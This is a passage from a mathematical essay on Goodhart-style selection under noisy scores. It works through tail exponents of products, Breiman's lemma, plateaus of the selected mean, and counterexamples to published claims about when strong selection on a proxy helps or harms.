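The score VW exceeds t whenever V exceeds some value v and W exceeds t/v. The chance of that is exp(−(v^a + (t/v)^b)), so the most likely route to a score of t is the one that minimises v^a + w^b subject to vw = t. Setting the derivative to zero gives

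v = (b/a)^(1/(a+b))·t^(b/(a+b)).

At this point v^a and w^b are both proportional to t^(ab/(a+b)), so the tail of the product has exponent ab/(a+b), which is smaller than both a and b.

For example, let a = b = 2 and t = 25. The most likely way for the product vw to reach t is v = w = 5, where the sum of squares is 50. With v = 10 and w = 2.5 the sum is about 106, and with v = 25 and w = 1 it is 626. For any t the minimum sum is 2t, so the chance of the product exceeding t falls roughly like exp(−2t), which is an exponential tail even though both factors have normal tails.

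This calculation considers only one of many routes to the threshold. Dębicki, Farkas and Hashorva (2013), in *Random Scaling of Gumbel Risks*, show that the others don't change the exponent. They cut the relevant range of one factor into steps of length 1. The number of steps grows only as a power of t, and no step contributes much more than the most likely route does, so the total has the same exponent. They also extend the rule to any number of factors by adding the reciprocals of all their exponents. Two normal factors give 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and a third would give 3/2, for an exponent of 2/3.

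The table applies the rule to four pairs. "Normal" here means the positive half of a normal distribution.

| True value V | Multiplier W | Tail exponent of the score | Typical true value at score t grows like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 1 (borderline) | t^(1/2) |
| Normal | Exponential | 2/3 (heavy) | t^(1/3) |
| Exponential | Normal | 2/3 (heavy) | t^(2/3) |
| Exponential | Exponential | 1/2 (heavy) | t^(1/2) |

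The typical true value grows without limit in every row, including the three where the score has a heavy tail. The second and third rows have the same tail exponent but very different growth rates, because the factor with the heavier tail contributes more to a large product. The true value therefore grows faster when it is the factor with the heavier tail.

Arendarczyk and Debicki (2009) derived the tail rule, with exact constants, in *Asymptotics of supremum distribution of a Gaussian process over a Weibullian time*, which studies how high a random path climbs when its duration is also random. That problem leads to a normal variable multiplied by a random spread, the same form as the errors here. *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* (2021) proves the rule for factors that can be negative, provided they are symmetric about zero.

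A product of light-tailed factors can be heavy-tailed. Kamarauskas, Slabovas and Šiaulys (2026), in *Asymptotic Expansions for Products of Weibull Random Variables*, give an example with eleven factors of exponent 10, each with a far lighter tail than a normal distribution. Their product has exponent 10/11, which makes it heavy-tailed. Liu and Tang (2010), in *The Subexponential Product Convolution of Two Weibull-Type Distributions*, proved that under mild conditions the product of two factors is subexponential if the reciprocals of their exponents add up to more than 1. For two normal factors the sum is exactly 1, and Liu and Tang use this case to show that the condition is necessary.

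If noise has an exponential tail, multiplying it by any independent positive factor without an upper bound makes it heavy-tailed, no matter how rarely that factor is large. *Asymptotic tail behavior of phase-type scale mixture distributions* (Rojas-Nandayapa and Xie, 2015) gives a short proof for a broad class of such variables and credits earlier authors with the result.

### Normal noise with spread V^γ

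The same minimisation works for the additive model, in which a candidate's score is its true value plus noise of varying spread. The results for this model are derived here with standard tools and don't come from a published paper.

Let V and Z be independent standard normal variables. For positive V, the score is

U = V + V^γ·Z,

where the exponent γ > 0 sets how fast the spread rises. With γ = 1 the spread is proportional to the true value, and with γ = 2 it quadruples when the true value doubles. To keep things simple, suppose that candidates with negative V are measured exactly, so that none of them passes a positive threshold. (If the spread also grew as V became more negative, very bad candidates could pass too, which is a separate problem.) The baseline is zero.

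A candidate worth v passes the threshold t if Z is at least (t − v)/v^γ. The most likely way to pass therefore minimises

v²/2 + (t − v)²/(2v^(2γ)).

At high thresholds the best v turns out to be small compared with t, so we can replace t − v by t. The minimum is then at

v = γ^(1/(2(1+γ)))·t^(1/(1+γ)).

The power of t is below 1, so v is indeed small compared with t when t is large. To leading order, the selected true value is √t when γ = 1 and about 1.12 times the cube root of t when γ = 2.

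With γ = 1, the approximation √t is already good at moderate thresholds such as t = 4, which about 1.1 per cent of candidates pass. Numerical integration gives a mean true value of 2.06 at t = 4 (√t = 2.00), 3.12 at t = 10 (√t = 3.16) and 3.79 at t = 15 (√t = 3.87).

### A heavy tail that does no harm

The errors V^γ·Z have tail exponent 2/(1 + γ) by the product rule, because V^γ has exponent 2/γ and Z has exponent 2. They are therefore light-tailed for γ below 1, borderline for γ = 1 and heavy-tailed for γ above 1. For γ above 1, they also satisfy Liu and Tang's condition, so they are subexponential. Since V has a normal tail, which is far lighter, V and the errors then meet every requirement of the heavy-tail theorem in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* except independence.

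Shuffling the errors among the candidates would supply it, as in the lognormal example, and the outcome would then depend on γ:

- For γ below 1, the selected mean would still grow without limit.
- For γ = 1, it would level off at 1, the same plateau as with exponential noise of mean 1.
- For γ above 1, it would return to the baseline of zero.

Without the shuffle, the mean true value of the selected candidates grows without limit in all three cases. Shuffling can make a large difference at thresholds that a very strict selector might use. With γ = 2 and t = 43, about one candidate in a million passes, and the mean true value is 4.0, whereas after shuffling it would be about 0.2.

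As with lognormal errors, the largest errors occur on the best candidates. An ordinary candidate worth 1 has a spread of 1 and would need an error 42 times its spread to pass. A candidate worth 4 has a spread of 16 and needs an error of 39, less than two and a half times its spread.

### Gain for a given selection pressure

As with the two groups, it is fairer to compare the models when each keeps the same fraction of candidates than at equal thresholds. At equal thresholds, a faster rise in spread seems worse because a cube root grows more slowly than a square root.

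The answer has a simple geometric form. V and Z are independent standard normals, so the likelihood of a pair (v, z) depends only on v² + z², its squared distance from the origin. At the cheapest point found above, z² = v²/γ, and the squared distance is

d² = v²·(1 + 1/γ).

The chance of passing is then about exp(−d²/2), ignoring slowly varying factors. Perfect selection of the same strictness would have its cutoff near V = d. The imperfect score therefore yields a fraction

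v/d = √(γ/(1 + γ))

of what perfect selection would yield. That is 71 per cent for γ = 1 and 82 per cent for γ = 2. Constant normal noise as wide as V also gives 71 per cent, because the cheapest way to reach a given total is then to split it equally between V and the noise. So noise that grows in proportion to value ends up costing a strict selector no more than noise that never grows, and noise that grows faster costs less.

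The next table shows how quickly the models approach these limits. It gives the mean true value of the selected candidates as a percentage of the mean under perfect selection, which is 2.67 for the top 1 per cent and 4.95 for the top one in a million. All the figures come from direct calculation or numerical integration.

| Spread of the error | Correlation of score and true value | Top 1% | Top one in a million | Limit |
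|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 1 | 0.71 | 70.7% | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| V^0.1 | 0.83 | 73.2% | 70.5% | 30.2% |
| V | 0.82 | 78.2% | 75.1% | 70.7% |
| V² | 0.63 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 81.6% |

Correlation with the true value, the usual measure of a score's quality, would mislead a strict selector here. The score with spread V² has the lowest correlation of the four but gives the best selection at both levels. Its very large errors on a few excellent candidates lower the correlation, but they also lift some of those candidates over the threshold. They drop others far below it, which is why the figure is not 100 per cent.

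When the spread of the errors rises with value, the limiting fraction doesn't depend on their overall size. Making every spread ten times as large, so that σ(V) = 10·V^γ, raises the cutoff score but leaves the limiting fraction at √(γ/(1 + γ)). By contrast, constant noise ten times as wide as V would cut the fraction from 71 to 10 per cent.

These limits are also more favorable than in the lognormal case, where the share of the possible gain goes to zero. When V and Z are normal, the noise shrinks the true value by a fixed proportion, whereas in the lognormal case it shrinks the logarithm of the true value that way.

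For the purely multiplicative scores, the same reasoning gives a limit of (b/(a + b))^(1/a). A normal true value with a normal multiplier again gives 71 per cent. An exponential multiplier lowers that to 58 per cent, because more of a high score comes from luck when the multiplier has a heavier tail.

### Why slowly rising spread has the worst limit

When γ = 0.1, the spread hardly rises with value, so for practical purposes it behaves almost like a constant one. This makes the 30 per cent limit look wrong at first.

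With constant noise, a higher true value helps a candidate only by reducing the error it needs for a high score, and that is enough to deliver 71 per cent. If the spread rises even slowly with V, it eventually becomes so large that V makes up a negligible part of a high score. Reducing the required error by v then hardly matters, and true value can help only by widening the spread. With γ = 0.1, doubling V widens the spread by only 7 per cent, so large errors come mainly from extreme values of Z, which are luck.

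With γ = 1, the reduction in the required error also stops mattering, but doubling V doubles the spread, which is enough to keep the limit at 71 per cent.

The weak link between true value and error spread matters much only under extremely strict selection. V^0.1 is only 1.26 when V is ten standard deviations above its mean. Even among the top one in a million, a score with error spread V^0.1 performs within a fraction of a percentage point of one with constant noise. By the same minimisation, the fraction falls to one half only when the typical selected candidate has a true value of about 8,600 standard deviations. No real population contains such a candidate, so a selector whose errors widen this slowly can safely use the constant-noise figure of 71 per cent.

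### A poor estimate can still rank well

As in the two-group example, rising spread makes the score a worse estimate of true value. With constant noise, the cutoff score for the top one in a million is about 6.7, and the selected candidates have a mean true value of 3.5. The cutoff and mean are about 14 and 3.7 with spread V, and about 43 and 4.0 with spread V². The cutoff score goes from about twice the mean true value to nearly eleven times it, while the selected candidates get slightly better.

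A steeper rise makes the contrast extreme. With γ = 9, about one candidate in a million scores above a million. These candidates have a mean true value of about 4.6, so their scores are on average more than 200,000 times their true values. Equally strict selection on true value itself would give a mean of 4.95.

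## Heavy-tailed multipliers and gains that level off

With the lognormal and light-tailed multipliers considered so far, the selected mean grows without limit. With a power-law tail, it usually levels off above the baseline, at a value that depends on the tail index and the distribution of the true values.

### Breiman's lemma

Suppose P(W > w) falls as w to the power −α. A candidate worth v passes the threshold t if W is at least t/v, and at high thresholds its chance of that is v^α times the chance of a candidate worth 1. With α = 3, a candidate worth 2 is eight times as likely to pass as a candidate worth 1, whether the threshold is 100 or 10,000. Averaging over all candidates gives

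P(VW > t) / P(W > t) → E[V^α].

This result is called Breiman's lemma, after *On some limit theorems similar to the arc-sin law* (Breiman, 1965). According to *A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector* (Cui and Wang, 2024), Breiman stated it only for indices between 0 and 1, and Cline and Samorodnitsky later gave the full version.

V and W must be independent and nonnegative. Ho and Dombry (2017), in *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution*, give two alternative conditions on the tails. If the tail of W follows a power law only up to a slowly changing factor, such as a logarithm, E[V^(α+ε)] must be finite for some ε > 0. If the tail of W approaches C·w^(−α) for some constant C, a finite E[V^α] is enough. Either condition makes very large true values rare enough that a high score nearly always involves a large multiplier.

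The selected mean follows from the ratio E[V·h(V)]/E[h(V)], where h(v) is the chance of passing. At high thresholds h(v) is close to v^α·P(W > t), and the factor P(W > t) cancels:

E[V | VW ≥ t] → E[V^(α+1)] / E[V^α].

This is standard probability, not a published theorem about Goodhart's law. A result on vectors in *On the optimal prediction of extreme events* (Bobbia and Stoev, 2026) implies the corresponding statement about distributions: among the survivors, the distribution of V approaches the original distribution with each value v reweighted by v^α. By the same inequality for increasing functions as before, the limiting mean is at least the baseline, and it exceeds the baseline unless all candidates have the same value.

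The numerator contains one more power of V than Breiman's lemma does, so V needs one more finite moment. Kulik and Soulier (2013, *Heavy tailed time series with extremal independence*) add a moment condition for the same reason when they move from the limiting distribution of observations after an extreme one to the limiting mean.

If V lacks that moment, the mean doesn't level off. For example, suppose V and W have power-law tails with indices 2.5 and 2, and both have a minimum of 1. The median true value among the survivors approaches 4, compared with 1.3 among all candidates. But the mean rises from 13 at a threshold of 100 to 133 at a threshold of 10,000, because a few extremely valuable candidates raise it.

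### How high the plateau is

The limit is easy to calculate for common distributions of V:

- For V exponential with mean 1, it is α + 1.
- For V uniform between 0 and 1, it is (α + 1)/(α + 2).
- For V lognormal with log-variance s², it is the baseline times exp(αs²).

The table uses α = 3 and a multiplier with a Pareto distribution, which is an exact power law above a minimum, here 1. The last column gives the limit for a power-law error of index 3 that is added to V and independent of it.

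| True value V | Baseline | Mean among the top 1% | Limit, multiplicative error | Limit, independent additive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1.00 | 3.93 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Lognormal, μ = 0, s = 1 | 1.65 | 12.6 | 33.1 | 1.65 |

For uniform V, the mean reaches 0.8 at a threshold of 1, which a quarter of all candidates pass, and stays there at higher thresholds. For exponential V, the mean among the top 1 per cent is within 2 per cent of its limit, so a selector could pick at random from that group and do almost as well as by picking the highest scorer. For lognormal V, the mean among the top 1 per cent is still well below its limit, and it comes within 1 per cent of the limit only when selection is narrowed to about one candidate in a million.

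The plateau is lower when the multiplier has a heavier tail. For exponential V, it falls from 11 at α = 10 to 4 at α = 3 and 2 at α = 1. This also explains why a lognormal multiplier produces no plateau. Its tail gets steeper further out, and near a multiplier of w it resembles a power law with an index of about (log w)/τ². This local index increases with the threshold, so the level at which the gain would flatten keeps rising too.

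The mean can also approach its plateau from above. Suppose V is exponential and the score is exact for 999 candidates in 1,000, while the other gets a Pareto multiplier of index 3. As selection gets stricter, the mean rises to about 10.3 at a threshold of t = 11, which one candidate in 47,000 passes. Up to that point, most survivors have accurate scores. But accurately scored candidates become exponentially rarer as the threshold rises, while the chance of a large multiplier shrinks only as a power of the threshold. By t = 20, which one candidate in 1.3 million passes, the mean has fallen to 4.05. Most of the gain is gone by then, though the survivors' mean is still about four times that of all candidates.

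### Noise whose scale is any function of V

The same argument works for U = V + σ(V)·Z if the noise Z has a power-law upper tail of index α. A candidate worth v passes if Z is at least (t − v)/σ(v). When the threshold t is high, v is negligible next to it, and the chance of passing is approximately σ(v)^α·P(Z > t). *Limit theorems for long memory stochastic volatility models with infinite variance* (2011) uses this step for financial returns, where σ is market volatility and Z is a random shock. The chance of an extreme return, divided by the chance of an equally extreme shock, tends to E[σ^α].

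Applied to selection, the weights σ(v)^α give

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V·σ(V)^α] / E[σ(V)^α] = E[V] + Cov(V, σ(V)^α) / E[σ(V)^α].

This formula is also derived here with standard tools. It holds if the tail of V is lighter than that of Z by slightly more than a factor of t, and if E[σ(V)^(α+ε)] and E[|V|·σ(V)^(α+ε)] are finite for some ε > 0. These conditions keep V from reaching the threshold on its own and keep a few candidates with very large spreads from dominating.

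The sign of the covariance determines whether strong selection helps. If the spread rises with V, the covariance is positive and the mean settles above the baseline. If the spread is constant, the covariance is zero and the mean returns to the baseline, as in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. If the spread falls as V rises, the covariance is negative and the mean settles below the baseline. Multiplying every spread by the same constant doesn't change the limit, but it does change how strict selection must be to get near it.

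Suppose V is exponential with mean 1, α = 3 and σ(V) = 1 + V, so that the noise has a fixed part and a part proportional to value. Then E[σ(V)³] = 16 and the covariance of V and σ(V)³ is 33, so the mean rises from 1 to 1 + 33/16, or about 3.1. The fixed part of the noise lowers the plateau from 4 but doesn't remove it.

Suppose α = 2 for the two equally common groups worth 0 and 1. Noise with this index has infinite variance, so σ is now a scale factor rather than a standard deviation. The good group's share of the survivors approaches σ(1)²/(σ(0)² + σ(1)²).

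| Spread at V = 0 and at V = 1 | Good group's share at t = 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (rising) | 83% | 80% |
| 1 and 1 (constant) | 55% | 50% |
| 2 and 1 (falling) | 24% | 20% |

(The figures for t = 10 assume that the noise already follows its power law at the errors needed to pass.)

Under normal noise, the group with the wider errors eventually made up nearly all the survivors. With heavy tails, its advantage levels off at a factor of 2^α, which is 4 for α = 2. With α = 10 the factor would be 1,024, and the good group would make up 99.9 per cent of survivors in the rising case. Heavy tails therefore limit both the benefit of rising spread and the damage from falling spread.

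The multiplier's tail can also depend on V. Cui and Wang extend Breiman's lemma to cases where P(W > w given V = v) is approximately s(v)·P(W > w) for large w, where s is a positive function. The weights then become s(v)·v^α. If large relative errors are less common for valuable candidates, s falls as v rises, which lowers the plateau. If s(v) were proportional to v^(−α), every candidate would have the same chance of a very high score, and the mean would return to the baseline.

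### When the true value has the heavier tail

*A stochastic volatility model with flexible extremal dependence structure* (2013) describes the general principle behind Breiman's lemma, which is that a product of two independent factors gets its tail behaviour from the factor with the heavier tail. If that factor is V, the gains no longer level off.

Suppose V has a power-law tail of index b and W has slightly more than b moments. Breiman's lemma then applies with the roles reversed, and a high score reweights the multipliers by w^b instead of reweighting the true values. Since V = U/W, the expected true value at a high score u is approximately

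u·E[W^(b−1)] / E[W^b],

which is proportional to the score. For a lognormal multiplier with mean 1, the constant of proportionality is exp(−(b − 1)τ²). With b = 3 and τ = 0.1, roughly a 10 per cent error, the expected value is 98 per cent of the score. With τ = 1 it is only 13.5 per cent, so the scores overstate the values more than sevenfold. The selector in that case still gets 37 per cent of what perfect selection would yield, however strict the selection. With lognormal V, by contrast, that share goes to zero.

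El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that when errors are additive and independent, the correlation between score and true value among the survivors goes to 1 if the true value has the heavier power-law tail. An additive error becomes negligible compared with a large enough true value, but a multiplier that doubles the estimate does so at every scale.

If V and W follow the same Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, neither factor dominates. At a score of u = 1,000, the true value is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. The expected true value is (u − 1)/log u, or about 145, while the median is √u, or about 32. The usual form of the lemma doesn't apply here because E[V^α] is infinite. *Asymptotics of randomly weighted sums without moment conditions of random weights* (2026) extends it to some cases where that moment is infinite.

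### Adding an independent error

Real scores can contain several kinds of error at once. A reviewer might misjudge a proposal's benefits by some percentage, and a clerk might then occasionally type the wrong number. To model this, let the score be

U = VW + Y,

where Y is an error independent of both V and W.

Y doesn't affect the limit if its tail is lighter than that of VW. If both have power-law tails with the same index, the limit lies between the plateau and the baseline. For exponential V and Pareto errors W and Y, both with index 3 and minimum 1, a candidate with true value v has weight v³ + 1. The mean true value then settles at (24 + 1)/(6 + 1), or about 3.6, instead of the 4 it would reach without Y.

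If Y has a heavier tail than VW, the mean returns to the baseline, as in the heavy-tail theorem, provided the candidates that still pass because of VW are too rare to keep it higher. When W has a power-law tail and V has enough moments for the plateau, any difference between the tail indices of W and Y is enough, because the mean among those candidates is bounded.

So even when one error is harmless in the limit by itself, adding a second can eliminate the entire gain. If we add a Pareto error of index 3 and minimum 1 to the lognormal example with s = τ = 1, the mean must eventually return to 1.65, because a power law has a heavier tail than any lognormal. To show how soon this happens, the next table gives approximate figures calculated from the two tails.

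| Threshold | Share of candidates that pass | Share of survivors that passed because of Y | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 504 | One in a million | 0.8% | 43 |
| 5,000 | One in 10 billion | 8% | 120 |
| 17,600 | One in 2.7 trillion | 50% | 122 |
| 100,000 | One in a quadrillion | 99% | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | One in 10¹⁸ | Over 99.99% | 1.65 |

The mean peaks at about 140, near a score of 10,000. Fewer than one candidate in 200 billion reaches that score. The additive error doesn't produce high scores as often as the product does until the score reaches about 17,600. To find one candidate with a score that high, a selector would typically have to search a pool more than 300 times the human population. The additive error is therefore irrelevant to any real selector, even though it alone determines the limit.

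The loss can also come much sooner. Let V be exponential with mean 1, W Pareto with index 3, and Y Pareto with index 2.5, where both Pareto variables have a minimum of 1. The two sources of high scores are then equally common near a threshold of 36. About one candidate in 3,500 passes that threshold, and a large funder or a university admissions office could easily be that selective. The mean of V there is roughly 2.6, well below the plateau of 4 that the multiplicative error alone would give.

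### Limits and feasible selection

Both examples return to the baseline, but only one does so within the range of ordinary selection. A limit theorem gives the same result for both, because it depends only on which tail is heavier, not on where the heavier tail starts to dominate. That point depends on the size and frequency of each error as well as on the tail indices.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang noticed the same gap in a numerical example with independent errors. They gave the true value a power-law tail of index 6. The error had a much heavier tail, of index 2.5, but its standard deviation was 256 times smaller than the true value's. The correlation between score and value turned negative only when selection kept about one candidate in four million.

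The limit also depends on parts of the tail that nobody has observed. Suppose V is exponential and W is Pareto with index 3, but no multiplier can exceed 1,000. A score of a million then guarantees a true value of at least 1,000, so the selected mean grows without bound as the threshold rises. Yet the cap has hardly any effect at realistic thresholds. The mean is close to 4 from the top 1 per cent onwards, and it is only 4.2 at a threshold of 1,000, which one candidate in 180 million passes. A selector with a few million past scores couldn't tell from them whether the cap exists.

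For a practical decision, comparing the sources of high scores at the threshold in use is more useful than asking which has the heaviest tail. If ten thousand candidates compete for one place, the relevant comparison is how often each kind of error produces a score that only one candidate in ten thousand reaches. A selector can estimate this from a large enough set of past candidates whose true values later became known, but estimating which tail is heaviest in the limit would require extrapolating beyond all of them.

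## Errors that are widest at low values

When the spread of the errors falls as true value rises, strong selection favours bad candidates, as the two groups with falling spread showed. Light-tailed errors don't prevent this, though Drake Thomas, who co-wrote *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* and helped prove the original theorems, hoped they might. He wrote in an online comment that he wouldn't be surprised by a theorem showing that, even without the independence assumption, catastrophic Goodhart doesn't happen if V is reasonably well behaved and the error is light-tailed at every given true value. He thought this condition was weak enough to occur in practice.

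His co-author Thomas Kwa found a counterexample. In it, true values are standard normal. Candidates with true values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with mean zero and variance 4, and the score is exact for all other candidates. The errors are unbiased and light-tailed at every true value. Kwa tentatively thought that the mean true value of the selected candidates would return to 0, the baseline.

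As the threshold t rises, the survivors' average true value tends to 1. Outside the noisy band, a candidate passes a high threshold only if it is worth at least t, which happens with probability roughly exp(−t²/2). Inside the band, a candidate worth v passes with probability roughly exp(−(t − v)²/8), which is far larger when t is high, so nearly all the survivors come from the band. Expanding the square shows that each extra unit of true value multiplies the chance of passing by about exp(t/4). That factor grows with t, so the survivors concentrate near the top of the band, where V = 1.

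The table compares Kwa's example with one in which every candidate has an independent normal error of variance 4. The figures come from numerical integration.

| Threshold t | Mean true value, errors only in the band | Mean true value, same errors for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 20 |
| Limit | 1 | No limit |

Kwa's main point still holds after the correction. Removing the errors of the best candidates makes the score more accurate, but the gain from selection, which was unlimited, then never exceeds 1 at high thresholds. He concluded that the success of selection under light-tailed noise is fragile because it depends on overestimating good candidates as much as bad ones.

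His limit of 0 would be right for power-law noise, because the survivors would be an ordinary sample from the band. With normal noise, the survivors concentrate near the band's upper edge, so moving the band to [−2, 0] gives the same limit. A band of [−2, −1] gives a limit of −1, which is worse than picking at random. So Thomas's conjecture fails even when the true values and errors are both normal.

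His condition fails because it restricts the errors at each true value separately, while selection depends on how the errors at different values compare. The proof of the light-tail theorem still works under a stronger condition, which requires the chance of an error above x to lie, at every true value, between two fixed multiples of one common tail that meets the theorem's requirement. Fixed multiples can't offset a ratio that goes to zero. This extension is a short calculation, not a published result. Kwa's example violates the stronger condition because it includes both zero and normal errors, and no multiple of a zero tail can match a normal one.

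### When the worst candidates have the widest errors

In Kwa's example the noisy candidates are mediocre. A small change makes the outcome much worse, a result again derived here with standard tools. Let V be standard normal. The score is exact when V is zero or positive, but a candidate with negative value v has a normal error with mean zero and variance v². The error for a candidate worth −3 therefore has a standard deviation of 3.

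A candidate worth −w passes the threshold t if its error is at least t + w, which is 1 + t/w times its spread. The most likely way to pass therefore minimises

w²/2 + (1 + t/w)²/2.

At high thresholds the minimum lies near w = √t, where the sum is about t. Passing on true value alone, with V above t, gives t²/2, which is far larger. The typical survivor is therefore worth about −√t. This mirrors the earlier result for errors that grow in proportion to positive values, where the typical survivor was worth +√t.

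| Threshold t | Share of candidates that pass | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.05 |
| 3 | One in 560 | 1.92 |
| 4 | One in 6,800 | −1.02 |
| 10 | One in 15 million | −3.56 |

The reversal between t = 3 and t = 4 is abrupt. At t = 3, three quarters of the survivors really are worth at least 3. Such candidates become about 40 times rarer by t = 4, while the overrated bad candidates become only about four times rarer.

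*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* contains an exercise with a similar answer. It asks for an example in which the error averages zero at every true value, and yet the selected mean falls to minus infinity. The appendix to *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* solves it by giving bad candidates one of two errors with equal chance. The following formulas carry out that idea, though the particular choice of functions is made here:

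- V has density ½·exp(−|v|), so positive and negative values are equally common.
- If V is zero or positive, the error is zero.
- If V is negative, the error is v² − v or −(v² − v), with equal chance.

A bad candidate with the positive error scores v + (v² − v) = v². A candidate can therefore pass the threshold t either by being worth at least t, which has probability ½·exp(−t), or by being worth −√t or less and overrated, which has probability ¼·exp(−√t). As t rises, the second probability shrinks much more slowly, so overrated candidates make up nearly all of those that pass. Their mean value is −(√t + 1), so the mean value of all passing candidates goes to minus infinity.

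This happens under quite ordinary selection pressure. At t = 1, 28 per cent of candidates pass and the mean true value is 0.67. At t = 4, 4.3 per cent pass and the mean is −1.3. At t = 9, one candidate in 80 passes and the mean is −3.9. The error at any given true value takes only two values, so it has no tail. No condition on the tail of the error at each true value could therefore have ruled out this example.

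According to the appendix, the method works for any distribution of V that has a finite mean and no lower bound. If very bad candidates are rarer than in this example, the method needs a function that grows faster than v² so that they still reach high scores often enough.

### Two exponential examples with opposite results

Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example with a heavy-tailed error. True values are exponential with mean 1, so they can't be negative. In the simplest version, the error of a candidate worth v is 1 plus an exponential variable with mean 1/v. The error is typically a few units for a candidate worth 1 and around 100 for one worth 0.01.

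Such a candidate has an error above x with probability exp(−v(x − 1)). Averaged over all candidates, this gives 1/x, a power-law tail of index 1. Among the candidates that pass a high threshold t, the weight of a value v is

exp(−v)·exp(−v(t − v − 1)) = exp(−v(t − v)).

For small v this is close to exp(−tv), an exponential distribution with mean 1/t. At t = 100 the selected mean is about 0.01, compared with a baseline of 1. As t grows, the mean approaches 0, the lowest possible value.

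In the general version, the error has a minimum of η and a power-law tail of index b − 1, and the selected mean is approximately (η/t)^(b − 1). With η = 1 and t = 100, changing b from 2 to 3 lowers the selected mean from 0.01 to 0.0001. The selected mean therefore falls faster when the errors as a whole have a lighter tail, the opposite of what the results for independent errors would suggest. This happens because a lighter tail in this model makes large errors rarer at every true value except those very close to zero, so a high score requires a candidate with an even lower true value.

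The example combines wide errors with bias. In the simplest version, the average error is 1 + 1/v, so the score overrates the worst candidates most. Bias of this kind can also make the score underrate them.

For the mirror image, keep the exponential true values but give the error of a candidate worth v an exponential distribution with mean v instead of 1/v. A candidate then passes a threshold above its value with probability exp(−(t − v)/v), and the weight of v among the survivors is proportional to

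exp(−v − t/v).

This is largest at v = √t. The selected mean grows like √t, and at t = 100 it is about 10.8. The errors are again heavy-tailed overall, because each is the product of two independent exponential variables. The two examples have the same distribution of true values and nearly the same kind of error at each value, but the earlier one gives the worst possible outcome, while this one gives a gain that grows without limit.

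This pair contradicts the summary table in Majka and El-Mhamdi's paper. The table's entry for a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error, with no assumption on independence, is "Strong Goodhart, worsening with tail lightness". That describes their example but not its mirror image. They are more careful elsewhere, and the abstract presents the result only as an example.

The mirror image has a lighter tail than the paper's power law, but the gain can be unlimited even with exactly the paper's distributions. Suppose V is exponential and the error is always exp(V). The error then exceeds x with probability 1/x, as in the simplest version of the paper's example. The score V + exp(V) rises with V, so selecting by score picks the highest true values. The mean true value at t = 100 is then about 5.6. An error that is an exact function of the true value is artificial, but this example shows that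 the separate distributions of true value and error don't determine the outcome of selection.

The entry for a light-tailed goal and a light-tailed error is also too broad. The outcome listed is "benign" Goodhart, in which the mean true value of the selected candidates goes to its maximum. In Kwa's example the goal and the error are both light-tailed, but the mean levels off at 1. The mean can even go to minus infinity when the errors have a lighter tail than the exponential. This happens if candidates with a negative true value v have normal errors with spread √|v| and all others are scored exactly.

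The claim can fail even for jointly normal variables if the error has a larger variance than the true value, a case that Majka and El-Mhamdi's proof excludes. Suppose the true value has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5. Their formula gives a selected mean of about −t/4. The error lowers the scores of good candidates and raises those of bad ones so much that candidates with higher true values score lower on average.

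### Equal variances, unequal tails

Checking that the errors have the same variance at every true value isn't enough to prevent this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved it with an example in which the error has mean zero and variance ε² at every true value, but strong selection still drives the mean true value of what is selected to minus infinity.

True values in the example are negative, and −V is exponential with mean 1, so the baseline is −1. At value v, half of the errors are a fixed negative number and the other half follow a power law with tail index

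3 + 1/(1 − v).

This index is 4 at v = 0 and falls towards 3 as v becomes more negative, so worse candidates have slightly thicker tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang set the power law's minimum and the fixed negative error for each v so that the mean and variance don't change with v.

Leaving out factors that vary little with v, the chance of passing a high threshold t is t⁻³·exp(−(ln t)/(1 − v)). For a candidate worth −w, multiplying by the original frequency exp(−w) gives a weight that is largest when

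w = √(ln t) − 1.

The mean value of the selected candidates therefore falls without limit, but extremely slowly. With ε = 1, numerical estimates give a mean of about −1.9 at a threshold of 100, which only about one candidate in 80 million passes, and about −3.4 at a threshold of a million. The theorem proves that unlimited harm is possible in principle, but no real selector would get far towards it in this example.

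The appendix to *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* leaves a related problem to the reader, which is to repeat the exercise with an upper bound on the variance of the error at every true value. A solution shows that the harm need not be so slow. We can keep the true values from before and again score the candidates with V ≥ 0 exactly. For negative v, write s = v² − v and let the error be

- s with probability 1/(1 + s²), and
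- −1/s otherwise.

This error has mean zero and variance 1 for every negative v. A bad candidate still scores v² when it gets the large error, but the probability of that is now only about 1/v⁴. Since this probability shrinks much more slowly than exp(−t), overrated bad candidates still make up most of those selected at high thresholds, and the selected mean still falls roughly like −√t. At t = 16, which about one candidate in 78,000 passes, the selected mean is −4.5. Adding an error of ±1 to the other candidates would give every candidate the same error variance without changing the limit.

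Comparing error variances can give the wrong prediction even when good candidates have the larger variance. Suppose half the candidates are worth 1 and have errors of +3 or −3, equally likely, while the other half are worth 0 and have standard normal errors. The good group's error variance is nine times the other group's. At t = 4, half of the good candidates pass, and they make up over 99.99 per cent of the survivors. Once t exceeds 4, no good candidate can pass, so every survivor is worth 0.

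Variance mostly reflects errors of ordinary size, but strong selection depends on how often errors are large enough to reach the threshold. If the error distributions at every true value have the same shape and differ only in scale, as in the model σ(V)·Z, higher variance also means more frequent large errors. If the shapes differ, a selector has to compare the upper tails directly.

### Spread that grows with magnitude

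Even when the shape is the same, "the error grows with the value" is ambiguous if true values can be negative, as the net benefit of a project can be. The error could grow with the signed value or with its magnitude. If it grows with magnitude, it is wide for very harmful projects as well as for very beneficial ones.

Purely multiplicative error is safe here. If the multiplier is positive, a harmful project always gets a negative score and can't pass a positive threshold. The danger comes from errors that can change the sign of the score. To study them, let V and Z be independent standard normal variables and let

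U = V + |V|^γ·Z.

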